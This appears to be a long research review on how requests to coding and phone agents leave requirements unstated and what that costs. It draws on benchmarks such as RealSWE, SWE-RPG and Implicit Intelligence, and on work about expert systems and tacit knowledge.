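If people instruct agents in much the same way as they instructed developers, the history of specifications supports five predictions.

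1. *Requests will omit what seems obvious to the requester.* DNV's surveyors didn't mention coffee with the captain, and programmers at the end of a project leave out its major decisions. People writing to an agent have the same reasons for silence, and may say even less if they are in a hurry. The prediction would be wrong if most of what requests lack turned out to be undecided, or if requesters did not recognise the missing requirements as things they had expected.

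2. *Agents will fill gaps well where conventions are general and badly where they are local.* Group B knew how to write compilers but not how this compiler's authors wanted it to grow. An agent has learned from a great deal of text about software in general, but far less of that text, if any, concerns the habits of a particular team. (The developers of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, needed specialists who could state their rules.) An agent may still recover local habits by reading a project's files, so it should do worst where the files don't reveal them or where it doesn't look.

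3. *Added text will bring diminishing returns.* Writers who think about their reader usually start with whatever matters most. Later sentences tend to prevent rarer mistakes, while every sentence gives the reader more to search through and the writer more to keep up to date. Suppose that each page of instructions closes a share *p* of the gaps that writing can still close, and that a share *u* of all gaps can't be closed by writing in advance. After *n* pages, the share of gaps that remains is

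   *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With made-up values of *u* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, the first page reduces the gaps from 100% to 60%, the second to 40%, the third to 30% and the fourth to 25%. No number of pages gets them below 20%. In this model, added text does no harm, but if long instructions distract or mislead an agent, results could get worse after some point. Projects in which people write a detailed specification before an agent starts coding can test this directly.

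4. *Questions will recover part of what is missing.* The art historian explained that his archive was on paper as soon as the analyst asked about file formats. A requester can answer an agent's question in the same way if he holds the requirement and the agent suspects a gap. Questions won't help when neither of them has thought of the subject, and they may produce an invented answer when the requester has no preference. Agents should therefore do better with questions than without, but still fall short of agents that receive the full requirements at the start.

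5. *Some requirements will appear only once a result is seen.* *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports that people who write specifications for coding agents keep developing their intentions as the software takes shape. If Brooks was right, a requester who has approved a detailed specification will often still want changes after trying the program. Some of those changes will correct the agent's mistakes, so a fair test has to count only the requests that ask for something the approved specification did not contain. They should be common for new products and rare for tasks such as sorting a list, where the requester knows beforehand what a correct result looks like.

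## How much do real requests to coding agents leave out, and what does it cost?

Some developers now let researchers read their conversations with coding agents, which makes it possible to count what people leave out of their requests. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with agents such as Claude Code. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares the opening messages from an earlier release of that collection with the problems used in agent benchmarks.

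### What people type first

Kim and colleagues kept 718 opening messages that asked an agent to write new code or fix a bug, after discarding text that a program had written. They compared these with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and used a language model to sort the contents of each request. A bug report can contain the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, environment details (such as the operating system) and other remarks. A feature request can contain the feature, its motivation and other remarks.

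In 88% of the real prompts, developers gave little more than the problem or the feature, sometimes adding a remark such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark problems were as sparse. The two sources differed most in how often they gave the motivation or the desired behaviour:

| Information | Real prompts | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
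| Steps to reproduce (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

Kim and colleagues give "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" as an example of a sparse request. An agent would know what is wrong but not what the server should do instead. The server could return an empty result, reject the input with an error message or ask for it again.

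Most real prompts are longer than that, perhaps because people paste in error messages, which count as part of the problem. Real prompts averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four benchmarks. Agents also often start with more than a person has typed. Of the 1,589 opening messages about new code or bugs, 523 were plans that Claude Code had drafted. Kim and colleagues discarded these plans and didn't count context files, so the 88% describes only what people write by hand.

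The developers in the collection had also chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied users of a company's internal coding assistant instead. In 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% of users opened by describing the symptom clearly but gave no view on its cause.

### The same tasks with less information

A sparse prompt does no harm if the agent can work out the rest. To measure the harm, Kim and colleagues produced several versions of the request for each of 381 benchmark tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 features), keeping the code and tests the same. The realistic versions used casual language, and nearly three-quarters of them contained only the problem or the feature, as in the real prompts. Seven models tried each task three times with the original request and three times with the realistic one.

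All seven models did worse with realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. On average, the models lost about one in seven of the tasks they had solved with the full description. Success rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on features.

Kim and colleagues then gave four of the models the same tasks with different kinds of information removed. Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the other remarks, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered success by another 8.0 points on average, and by at least 7 for each model. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received just the problem and the desired behaviour, it came within 3 points of its score with the original report.

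For feature requests, leaving out the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped 7.1 points, while the other three models dropped between 1.8 and 2.8, which could be chance. The benefit of stating the motivation is therefore less certain than that of stating the desired behaviour. A feature request already describes what the program should do, so the motivation adds less.

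An ordinary user may gain less than 8 points from adding a sentence about the desired behaviour. Each task in SWE-bench Pro comes with a list of requirements describing the behaviour its tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list with the problem description before sorting the information, so some of the "desired behaviour" they removed matched the tests more closely than what a hurried developer would type. They also used only tasks that had every kind of information, and these were harder than the tasks they left out.

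Omissions could look less harmful than they are if the models tested remember the original projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their accepted fixes from memory. In one task, the tests require a parameter named edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 thought of the parameter because it remembered when Django had introduced it. Kim and colleagues tested other models, but if those models also remembered some of the projects, the same omissions would do more harm in private code.

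None of the seven was among the strongest models available, so frontier models may lose more or less than 6.4 points.

### What the repository can supply

The environment and the reproduction steps probably matter so little because an agent can find them itself. It can look up which versions the project uses and write a short program that triggers the bug. But the code shows only what the program does now, which is what the user wants to change. The agent has to find the desired behaviour elsewhere, perhaps in the documentation, the tests or a similar function, and sometimes nobody has recorded it.

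One of the realistic requests is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." It doesn't specify how to declare, name or document an option, but Django has many other commands with options that an agent can copy. A request this short can be enough because it directs the agent to a part of the project where existing code shows most of the missing details.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* uses the same distinction. Reviewers checked SWE-bench Pro tasks and tried to separate ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying nearby code from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. A reader can't tell from a request's length which of these it contains.

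In RealSWE, six of the seven models cost more to run with the realistic requests, but only by about 6% on average. The extra searching did not recover the tasks they had lost.

### Reconstructing what nobody wrote down

Kim and colleagues could remove only information that somebody had once written down. Zhou and colleagues instead looked for requirements missing from the original requests. They interviewed ten experienced engineers from large technology companies about what developers need to know before they start, what they usually have to find out, and which omissions cause the most mistakes. They used the interviews to derive six categories and 57 sample questions with answers.

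They then collected more than 2,000 accepted changes to Python and Java projects and narrowed them down to 163 tasks with reliable tests. For each task, language-model agents wrote questions and answers covering whatever the request had left unclear, using the same kinds of evidence as for OpenRefine's CSV rule. A separate agent checked that the evidence supported each answer, and then two of the researchers reviewed it.

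A task had 4.53 unstated points on average and eight at most. The questions in this table are invented examples about vouchers in an online shop:

| Category | Average per task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Should the change affect vouchers that customers have already bought? |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Does "new customer" include someone who cancelled an order? |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Must it work with the old database? |
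| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | What should the function return if no voucher exists? |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Which module should contain the new code? |
| Data-structure semantics | 0.54 | Does an empty discount field mean zero or unknown? |

Zhou and colleagues tested three agent programs, each with six models, and ran every combination twice on every task. The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify each failed run, based on its record, by the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong.

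Depending on the combination of agent and model, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent did not recover the requirements. The share among failed runs was higher. For instance, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 39.3% of the tasks and failed on requirements in 40.5% of its runs, which is two-thirds of its failures (40.5 / 60.7).

Naming only the earliest mistake makes requirements look more important. If an agent overlooks a rule and then writes faulty code, the run counts as a requirements failure, even though it would still have failed if the agent had been told the rule. The labels may also depend on how openly an agent program records its reasoning. Codex with the same DeepSeek model solved about as many tasks as Claude Code, but the judge labeled only 26.4% of its runs as requirements failures and 23.9% as coding failures, compared with 7.4% coding failures for Claude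 Code. Another possible explanation is that the two programs fail in different ways. The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers on 46 of the 50 failures they checked, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

The judge also recorded which unstated points each agent had taken into account. The agents did best on the intent and scope of a change, and worse on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data. Claude Code covered 54% of the points about structure, its weakest category. Codex covered 42% each of the points about structure and data.

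This fits the prediction that agents are better at filling in general conventions than local ones, since projects differ in how they organise code and what their data fields mean. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare conventions an agent could find in the repository with ones it could not, so their results don't show why the agents missed these conventions.

### Five guesses in a row

Agents can guess most requirements correctly and still fail often, because a single wrong guess may be enough to make a patch unacceptable. Suppose a task has *n* unstated points, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and getting one right makes it neither more nor less likely to get another right. Then the chance of getting all of them right is

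*pⁿ*

With five points, which is close to the average in SWE-RPG, this gives:

- at 90% per point, 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%;
- at 80% per point, 0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33%.

A drop of ten points in the accuracy of each guess therefore nearly halves the number of fully correct results.

The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, and they often won't be. One file may settle all five points, so an agent gets them all right if it reads the file and all wrong if it overlooks it. If errors always occur together, an agent with 90% accuracy per point succeeds in 90% of runs. If they never do, each point fails in a different 10% of runs, and only 50% succeed. Without assuming independence, the success rate could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90%. For 80% accuracy per point, the range is 0% to 80%.

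Success rates are probably higher than they would be if each guess were independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each task leaves five points unstated, and an agent guesses all of them right on familiar projects and 80% of them right on unfamiliar ones. If half its tasks are of each kind, it averages 90% per point and gets all five right in (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2 = 66% of tasks, compared with 59% if every guess had an independent 90% chance of being right.

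The SWE-RPG results also suggest that some missed points fell in the same runs or did not affect the outcome. The average task has about one point on structure or data (0.47 + 0.54), and Codex missed 58% of these, or nearly 0.6 per run. It presumably missed points in other categories too. Yet no combination of agent and model failed on requirements in more than 46% of its runs.

### When a different solution would have worked

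A missed point can be harmless if the agent made a different choice that works just as well. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the unstated requirements from one accepted patch for each task. If the maintainers would have been equally happy with another design, some of the benchmark's requirements may just be one developer's choices. The tests come from the same patch, so they can have the same bias.

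In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details and could reject working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the description. In one problem, users wanted Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests load a function named get_annotation, a name that isn't in the request, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

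These percentages come from problems that a model often failed, so they don't apply to the whole benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, however, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all tasks are broken, some of them because their tests let incomplete fixes pass.

Kim and colleagues drew their tasks from both benchmarks, but they used the same tests for every version of a request. A test that nobody could pass lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The difference does grow if a test requires a detail that only the full description mentions, even if no user would care about that detail. They reduced this problem by always giving agents the function names and similar details that SWE-bench Pro supplies for some tasks.

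Researchers can also change a test that is too strict. Wu and colleagues let a model propose a fairer version, which counted only if the agent's code passed it and the unfixed code failed it. One agent had written a function to convert a battery's voltage to a percentage. It got all 22 values right, but its name differed from the one in the test. The function passed the revised test. The model proposed revisions in 14.6% of runs, and a review process approved about half of them.

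### When the missing information arrives later

Outside benchmarks, a developer who sees a wrong result can usually say so. Wu and colleagues simulated this by having a language model play a developer who responds to each attempt and gradually gives more information. They tested eleven agents, including some that ran frontier models, on 72 tasks. The agents solved 9.7% to 31.9% of the tasks after the first message and 56.9% to 81.9% within eight messages. GPT-6 Astra went from 12.5% to 81.9%.

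Incomplete first messages explain only part of that rise. In 22 of the tasks, the simulated developer raises a second problem later, so no agent could have solved those tasks after one message. The agents also got more attempts and learned what was wrong with the earlier ones, which would have helped even if the first message had been complete.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 tasks, either giving them all the requirements at the start or having a simulated developer make a vague request and reveal the rest in stages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when they came in stages, at more than twice the cost. GPT-5.5's success rate fell by almost as much.

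That drop is much larger than the one in RealSWE, but most of it doesn't seem to come from requirements that the agents never heard. In the first plans they wrote, some models already covered more than 80% of a task's goals, although the model that graded the plans may have been generous. When Raghavendra and colleagues had another model classify the failures, only about 12% of its labels were for requirements that the simulated developer had never mentioned. About a third were for requirements that the developer had stated and the agent had forgotten, and another third were for ordinary programming mistakes. People who give requirements one at a time therefore run the additional risk that the agent will lose track of them. (*SWE-Clar* tests a related situation, in which agents can question a client about incomplete requirements before they start coding.)

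Baumann and colleagues found that developers in real sessions interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and that only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the projects. A language model that scored the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. Most developers seem to get roughly what they want in the end, but with extra rounds and discarded code. Baumann and colleagues did not measure how many of the interruptions and objections were about something the developer had failed to mention.

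In a long project, a requester may also leave something out because they said it weeks ago. *Take It from Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents earlier conversations averaging 187 messages and asked them to take over the ongoing projects. In one case, a client wanted the battery connector moved to the back of a circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 had correctly noted from the conversation that the board needed eight mounting holes, but when it updated its list of requirements, it left out the whole mechanical layout.

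Across 37 changes in seven projects, agents delivered only 4.95% completely. When they received a correct list of requirements in place of the request and the conversation, they delivered 8.11%. The share of results that preserved earlier requirements rose from 51% to 91%, mostly because more of the projects could be built, which was necessary to pass that check. The share that could be built rose from 59% to 96%. Among those, the share that preserved earlier requirements rose only from 88% to 94%. The share that passed the tests for the requested change went from 11% to 9%.

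The study therefore adds little evidence about the effect of unstated requirements. The clients had stated their requirements earlier, and agents still failed at almost all the requested changes even when they had a correct list. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which do well on much harder tasks, so the tests may also have checked for details that the lists did not contain.

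## Do language models already know what instructions leave out?

A requester can safely leave something out if the agent already knows it. Nobody has to tell a coding agent that one bad input shouldn't crash a server, because programmers have complained about such crashes for decades and language models learn from what they wrote. Before this kind of training existed, engineers tried to give machines background knowledge by writing it down one rule at a time.

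### Know-how as written rules

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules programmers collected by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to advise doctors on severe infections. A typical rule gave a bacterium's probable identity based on its shape, its reaction to a stain and the way it grew. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. The judges rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five medical-school specialists, but hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

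From 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON daily to check that each customer's order contained all the right parts. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of such programs, because their rules don't change unless people update them as the world changes.

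Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called the work of getting rules out of specialists the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck described interviews in which a specialist gives the textbook rules, then adds that anyone who has seen enough patients knows those rules aren't really true. At that point, they wrote, knowledge threatens to become "ten thousand special cases".

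Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems also lacked common sense. In his example, a skin disease program given a description of a rusty old car might diagnose measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write everyday knowledge in formal logic until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. It grew to more than 20 million statements and took over 1,000 person-years of work. Organisations have used it for specialised tasks, such as finding suitable patients for medical studies, but it never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading, which Lenat had expected to begin in the mid-1990s.

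The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, retells a story about a man named Fred who shaves with an electric razor. Cyc treated the razor as part of Fred and, because it had a rule that people have no electrical parts, asked whether he was still a person while he was shaving. Somebody could easily have added a rule about razors, but the same problem can arise with hearing aids, headphones and any other electrical device a person holds or wears. Cyc's history suggests that people who try to write down common sense won't know when they have finished, though it doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

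### Learning from examples

The economist David Autor explains in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that people know how to do many things without knowing the rules they follow, so they can't write those rules into a program. His example is recognising a chair. A programmer might require legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no arms or no legs. If the programmer relaxes the requirements, the program starts accepting small tables.

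Machine learning avoids the problem because people only have to label pictures as "chair" or "not a chair", without stating the rule. The program predicts a label for each picture, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many examples, it can often classify pictures it has never seen. Similarly, the owner of the full disk could sort 500 old drafts into "keep" and "delete", and a program might learn to sort the rest, though neither he nor the program could state the rule.

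A large language model learns mainly by predicting how a text continues, so it doesn't need labels. It can predict the next sentence in a complaint about a deleted folder better if it has learned that people get upset when they lose their only copy of something. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares these models to writing, print and internet search, which also give people access to what others have created.

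Models may also ease Feigenbaum's bottleneck by sometimes putting into words what an expert can't. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models read experts' conversations and wrote down the know-how they found there. Models given this know-how gave better answers than models given what the experts themselves had been able to state, and it also helped human novices more than the experts' own statements did. However, the experiment with novices was brief, and the method needs recorded conversations, which many workplaces don't have.

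In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati worried that researchers were training systems on examples even for tasks where people already had explicit theories and knowledge of causes. That wastes knowledge people could have given the machine directly, and it makes the resulting system harder to inspect and correct.

Current agents can read rules written in ordinary language, which answers part of this worry, but they don't reliably look for the rules or follow them. The agents that Dang and colleagues tested usually failed to look up a project's rules even when told where to find them. HANDBOOK.md tests whether models follow a company's written policies in five business areas. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

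### Raised on text

Collins doubts that examples from text are enough, because people acquire collective tacit knowledge by growing up and working in groups, a process sociologists call *socialisation*. In the BCS interview *Artifictional intelligence*, he said that AI developers are trying to reproduce the brain even though human intelligence is "essentially collective".

Collins compares a society to a cauliflower, whose florets contain smaller florets. Gravitational-wave physicists are a group within physics, which is a group within science, and all of them share a language and basic morals with the people around them. Children learn to speak, and to tell truth from lies, in a small family that describes the world consistently. They learn written language later, at school, and specialist skills later still. A language model is trained on writing from the start, without that family upbringing,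 and its training text mixes trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Its developers then try to compensate by having people rate its answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

Collins gave an example of what goes wrong. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books, but one had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one apparently didn't exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. A referee objected that a newer version no longer made these mistakes. Collins replied that the developers might just have added a check against lists of real books, and that critics need to know how a problem was solved before they can say what the solution means.

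Baum (2020) reviews one of Collins's books in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* and describes him as an outsider to AI. Collins admits that he isn't up to date with the technology, but he defends criticism from outside. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster, and Collins thinks people still learned from the mistake, because it drew attention to how differently the winning programs played. That is a reasonable defence of making predictions, but it also means that Collins needs to say in advance which successes would count against his theory. Otherwise he could put any improvement down to a correction by the developers.

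He concedes that language models come closer to socialisation than any earlier AI. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, goes further and describes the models as a form of collective human knowledge that people draw out through conversation. She relies partly on her own long exchanges with ChatGPT-4, so her account is better read as a proposal than as a test. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that claims about models' linguistic abilities wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data could contain everything that matters about it.

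### Knowledge that stays in the room

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives a more specific reason why text may fall short. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One physicist called it professionally done, but none planned to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a type of argument against relativity that their field no longer took seriously.

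They had learned to make such judgements largely by talking to one another. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources, but people often share new knowledge in speech before anyone writes it down, as happened with the short lead in the TEA laser.

Collins and Thorne also tried to show that models depend on people having already discussed a problem. In the Monty Hall problem, one of three boxes contains a car and the other two each contain a goat. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Box A has the car with probability 1/3, so switching to box B wins it with probability 2/3. In April 2025, they gave 20 models a version set after the apocalypse, and all of them recommended switching. All ten people who answered the same question considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Someone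 who wants a goat should stay with box A, which contains one with probability 2/3.

The comparison behind this striking contrast isn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the fourteen replies, two of them because they gave an answer without an explanation. The people who sent those two may not have thought about goats either. The researchers had also just explained the original puzzle to the participants, who may have taken the apocalypse as a hint to look for a difference.

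Collins and Thorne expect models to pass the new version soon, once people have discussed it online. They think this happened with an earlier variation in which the boxes had glass doors. But Collins invented another version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They call this a puzzle, and it counts against their claim that models fail as soon as a question is new.

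### Can a model have tacit knowledge?

Collins asks where a model's knowledge comes from. Philosophers have also asked what would have to happen inside a model for it to have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which builds on an example by Gareth Evans.

Suppose a language has ten names and ten verbs, which make 100 two-word sentences such as "Anna sings". One speaker has memorised all 100 sentences separately. Another has learned the 20 words and combines them. Both understand the same sentences, and perhaps neither can state a rule. If an injury destroys whatever lets the second speaker understand "sings", she loses all ten sentences that contain it, while an injury to the first speaker might remove just one. On Davies's account, the second speaker tacitly knows what "sings" means, because a single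 inner state explains how she understands all ten.

Davies denied that neural networks could have this kind of structure. Budding argues that large language models can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do. If she is right, a model might have one internal state that makes it careful about side effects whenever it changes shared code, whether the code imports CSV files or draws diagrams. A model without such a state might be careful only in situations that resemble its training examples.

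This doesn't contradict Collins, because his definition of tacit knowledge concerns membership of a group, while Budding's concerns how a system is organised inside. A model could meet Budding's definition and still be unable to judge which papers physicists ignore. A requester can't tell from either definition whether an agent will use what it knows during a task.

### 205 requests to a simulated phone

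Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this with simulated iPhones. *Implicit Intelligence* contains 205 tasks, each with a short request and an unstated requirement that an agent can discover by looking at the phone's settings, files or apps. The tasks fall into four categories:

- *Implicit reasoning* (70 tasks): the agent has to work out an unstated goal from the situation. For example, someone who turns on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment may still want emergency calls to come through.
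- *Catastrophic risk* (56): it has to avoid doing irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file.
- *Privacy and security* (46): it shouldn't expose sensitive information, for instance by forwarding internal remarks about prices to a supplier.
- *Accessibility* (33): it has to adapt to the user's needs, such as larger text for someone with poor eyesight.

In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The agent has to connect the AirPods and switch on mono audio so that each person hears the whole recording. The phone's sound balance is also set far to one side, so one person would hear very little unless the agent centres it. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. GPT-5 did all this in eight steps. Across 11 models, 89% switched on mono audio, but only 11% also centred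 the balance.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by following a written description of what each action does. That description included rules hidden from the agents being tested, such as the one about the pause. The agents received the request and a list of available actions, and had up to 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then checked each run against a rubric, usually with three to five criteria, and an agent passed only if it met all of them.

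GPT-5.2 Pro did best of the 16 models in the original study, passing 48.3% of the tasks. A later leaderboard from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter has 30 entries, some of them for the same model with more reasoning. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | All tasks | Implicit reasoning | Catastrophic risk | Privacy and security | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high reasoning) | 53.2 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
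| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48.3 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high reasoning) | 45.9 | 38.6 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

The top four models' overall scores have margins of error of nearly 7 points, so their order is uncertain. DeepSeek R1 scored 22.4% in the original study and 34.6% on the leaderboard, which is another reason not to give small differences much weight. The leaderboard doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

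GPT-5.2 Pro met 72.7% of a task's criteria on average. If it had met each criterion independently with a probability of 72.7%, it would have passed 38% of tasks with three criteria (0.727³) and 28% of tasks with four (0.727⁴). It passed a larger share than that, so its mistakes were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

### Why half of the tasks is not half of ordinary use

The tasks were designed to be hard, so these scores don't mean that agents get half of everyday requests wrong. One language model drafted the tasks and another attempted them. When an attempt succeeded, the first model had to change the task so that the next attempt would fail. It was also supposed to let wrong actions appear to succeed, so that agents would get no warning. After people revised and checked the tasks, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any that every model in a group of leading models passed.

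Suppose an agent handles 950 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly. If a benchmark keeps only the 100 hardest requests, and these include all 50 that the agent failed, the agent scores 50%. A much worse agent could get the same score, so the score doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

For a task to be selected, at least one leading model also had to pass it completely, so no task was impossible for the models of the time. Two experts had to agree that an agent could discover the requirement and that other users would share the expectation.

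Some of the expectations are debatable. In one task, the user's phone is set to Swahili, with Kenya as its region, but live captions don't support Swahili. Under the rubric, the agent should choose British English for the captions. Many Kenyans might agree with that choice, but others might prefer to choose for themselves. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their tasks may not represent what people of different cultures, ages and technical backgrounds expect.

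### Knowing and checking

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 failed runs in which the agent had met some of the criteria and could have discovered what it was missing. Often the agent failed because it hadn't looked. In one task, someone at a lecture wanted captions, and most agents switched them on in the phone's settings. But the phone was sending the recording to an Apple TV in the lecture room, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash first checked where the sound was going, then switched on captions on the Apple TV.

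Agents also treated settings as independent. When a user at a theatre rehearsal wanted the phone to flash for calls, some agents turned on the flash but not the separate option that makes it work in silent mode, so the phone didn't flash. Other agents failed to undo temporary changes. For example, they turned off a user's background ocean sounds while she was reading and never turned them back on.

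In one case on the leaderboard, which resembles the task of clearing a full disk, a user asks an agent to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of the tasks overall, checked Reminders and kept the two the user still needed.

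The stronger models probably had enough general knowledge to infer that someone with an unfinished task may still need the file attached to it. They lacked the information that these two files were attached to unfinished tasks, which they could have found in one app. Many of the benchmark's failures therefore seem to come from not checking, which more general knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix.

### General and local conventions

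A convention is *general* if people follow it widely enough that a competent stranger would expect it. For example, people who ask for captions want to be able to read them, and people who clean up a disk want to keep their current work. Training text contains numerous examples of such expectations, including many that people never state as rules but reveal when they describe what they did or complain about what went wrong.

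A *local* convention holds for one team, one person or one week. A model can't learn it in training if people only mentioned it in conversation, kept it in private files or adopted it after the training ended. Some local conventions do get into the training text, such as Django's rules, which are public. But conventions can go out of date, as half of XCON's rules did within a year, and a model that had learned last year's rules for a company's products would make confident mistakes.

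General knowledge can even make a model overlook the facts of a particular case. Collins and Thorne call this *overshadowing* and describe two examples from GPT-4o, an older model. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a closed box has an even chance of surviving. When somebody asked about a cat that was already dead when it went into the box, the model still gave it a 50% chance of being alive. It also gave complicated instructions for taking a single goat across a river, as if the wolf and the cabbage of the traditional puzzle were there too. An agent that has seen thousands of projects do something one way may similarly overlook a sentence saying that this project does it differently.

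When the local fact is available somewhere, an agent can learn to look for it. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small town in which people ask questions such as "where is Lin Wei?" when they may want to know whether she is free to talk. The agent estimated how much a question left unsaid before deciding how many facts to look up. This raised its coverage of unstated needs by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an agent that skipped the estimate. The estimate made no difference when the agent already had the hidden facts or could not get them.

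An agent clearing the full disk can know that people keep invoices for their taxes, and it may find an email in which the owner's accountant asks for the 2019 invoices. If the accountant asked by phone and nobody wrote it down, the agent can only be cautious with old invoices or ask the owner.

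## Do longer and more detailed instructions solve the problem?

The owner of the full disk could give the agent two pages of instructions instead of one sentence, covering his accountant's phone call, the contracts he copies, the drafts he still needs and anything else he thinks of. The extra text helps if it prevents a mistake the agent would otherwise have made, and if the agent can still follow every instruction in the longer version.

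### Sixty requirements, stated and omitted

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They had language models explain code, give travel advice and describe products for an online shop. For each task, they collected 20 requirements from published prompts, a model's list of things that could go wrong, and mistakes in models' answers. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. One requirement for travel advice was to warn about the weather.

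Each prompt stated 10 of a job's 20 requirements, and the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A short program or a language model then checked the answers against all 20.

Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases, they still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. Developers often asked for things the models did anyway. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without seeing them.

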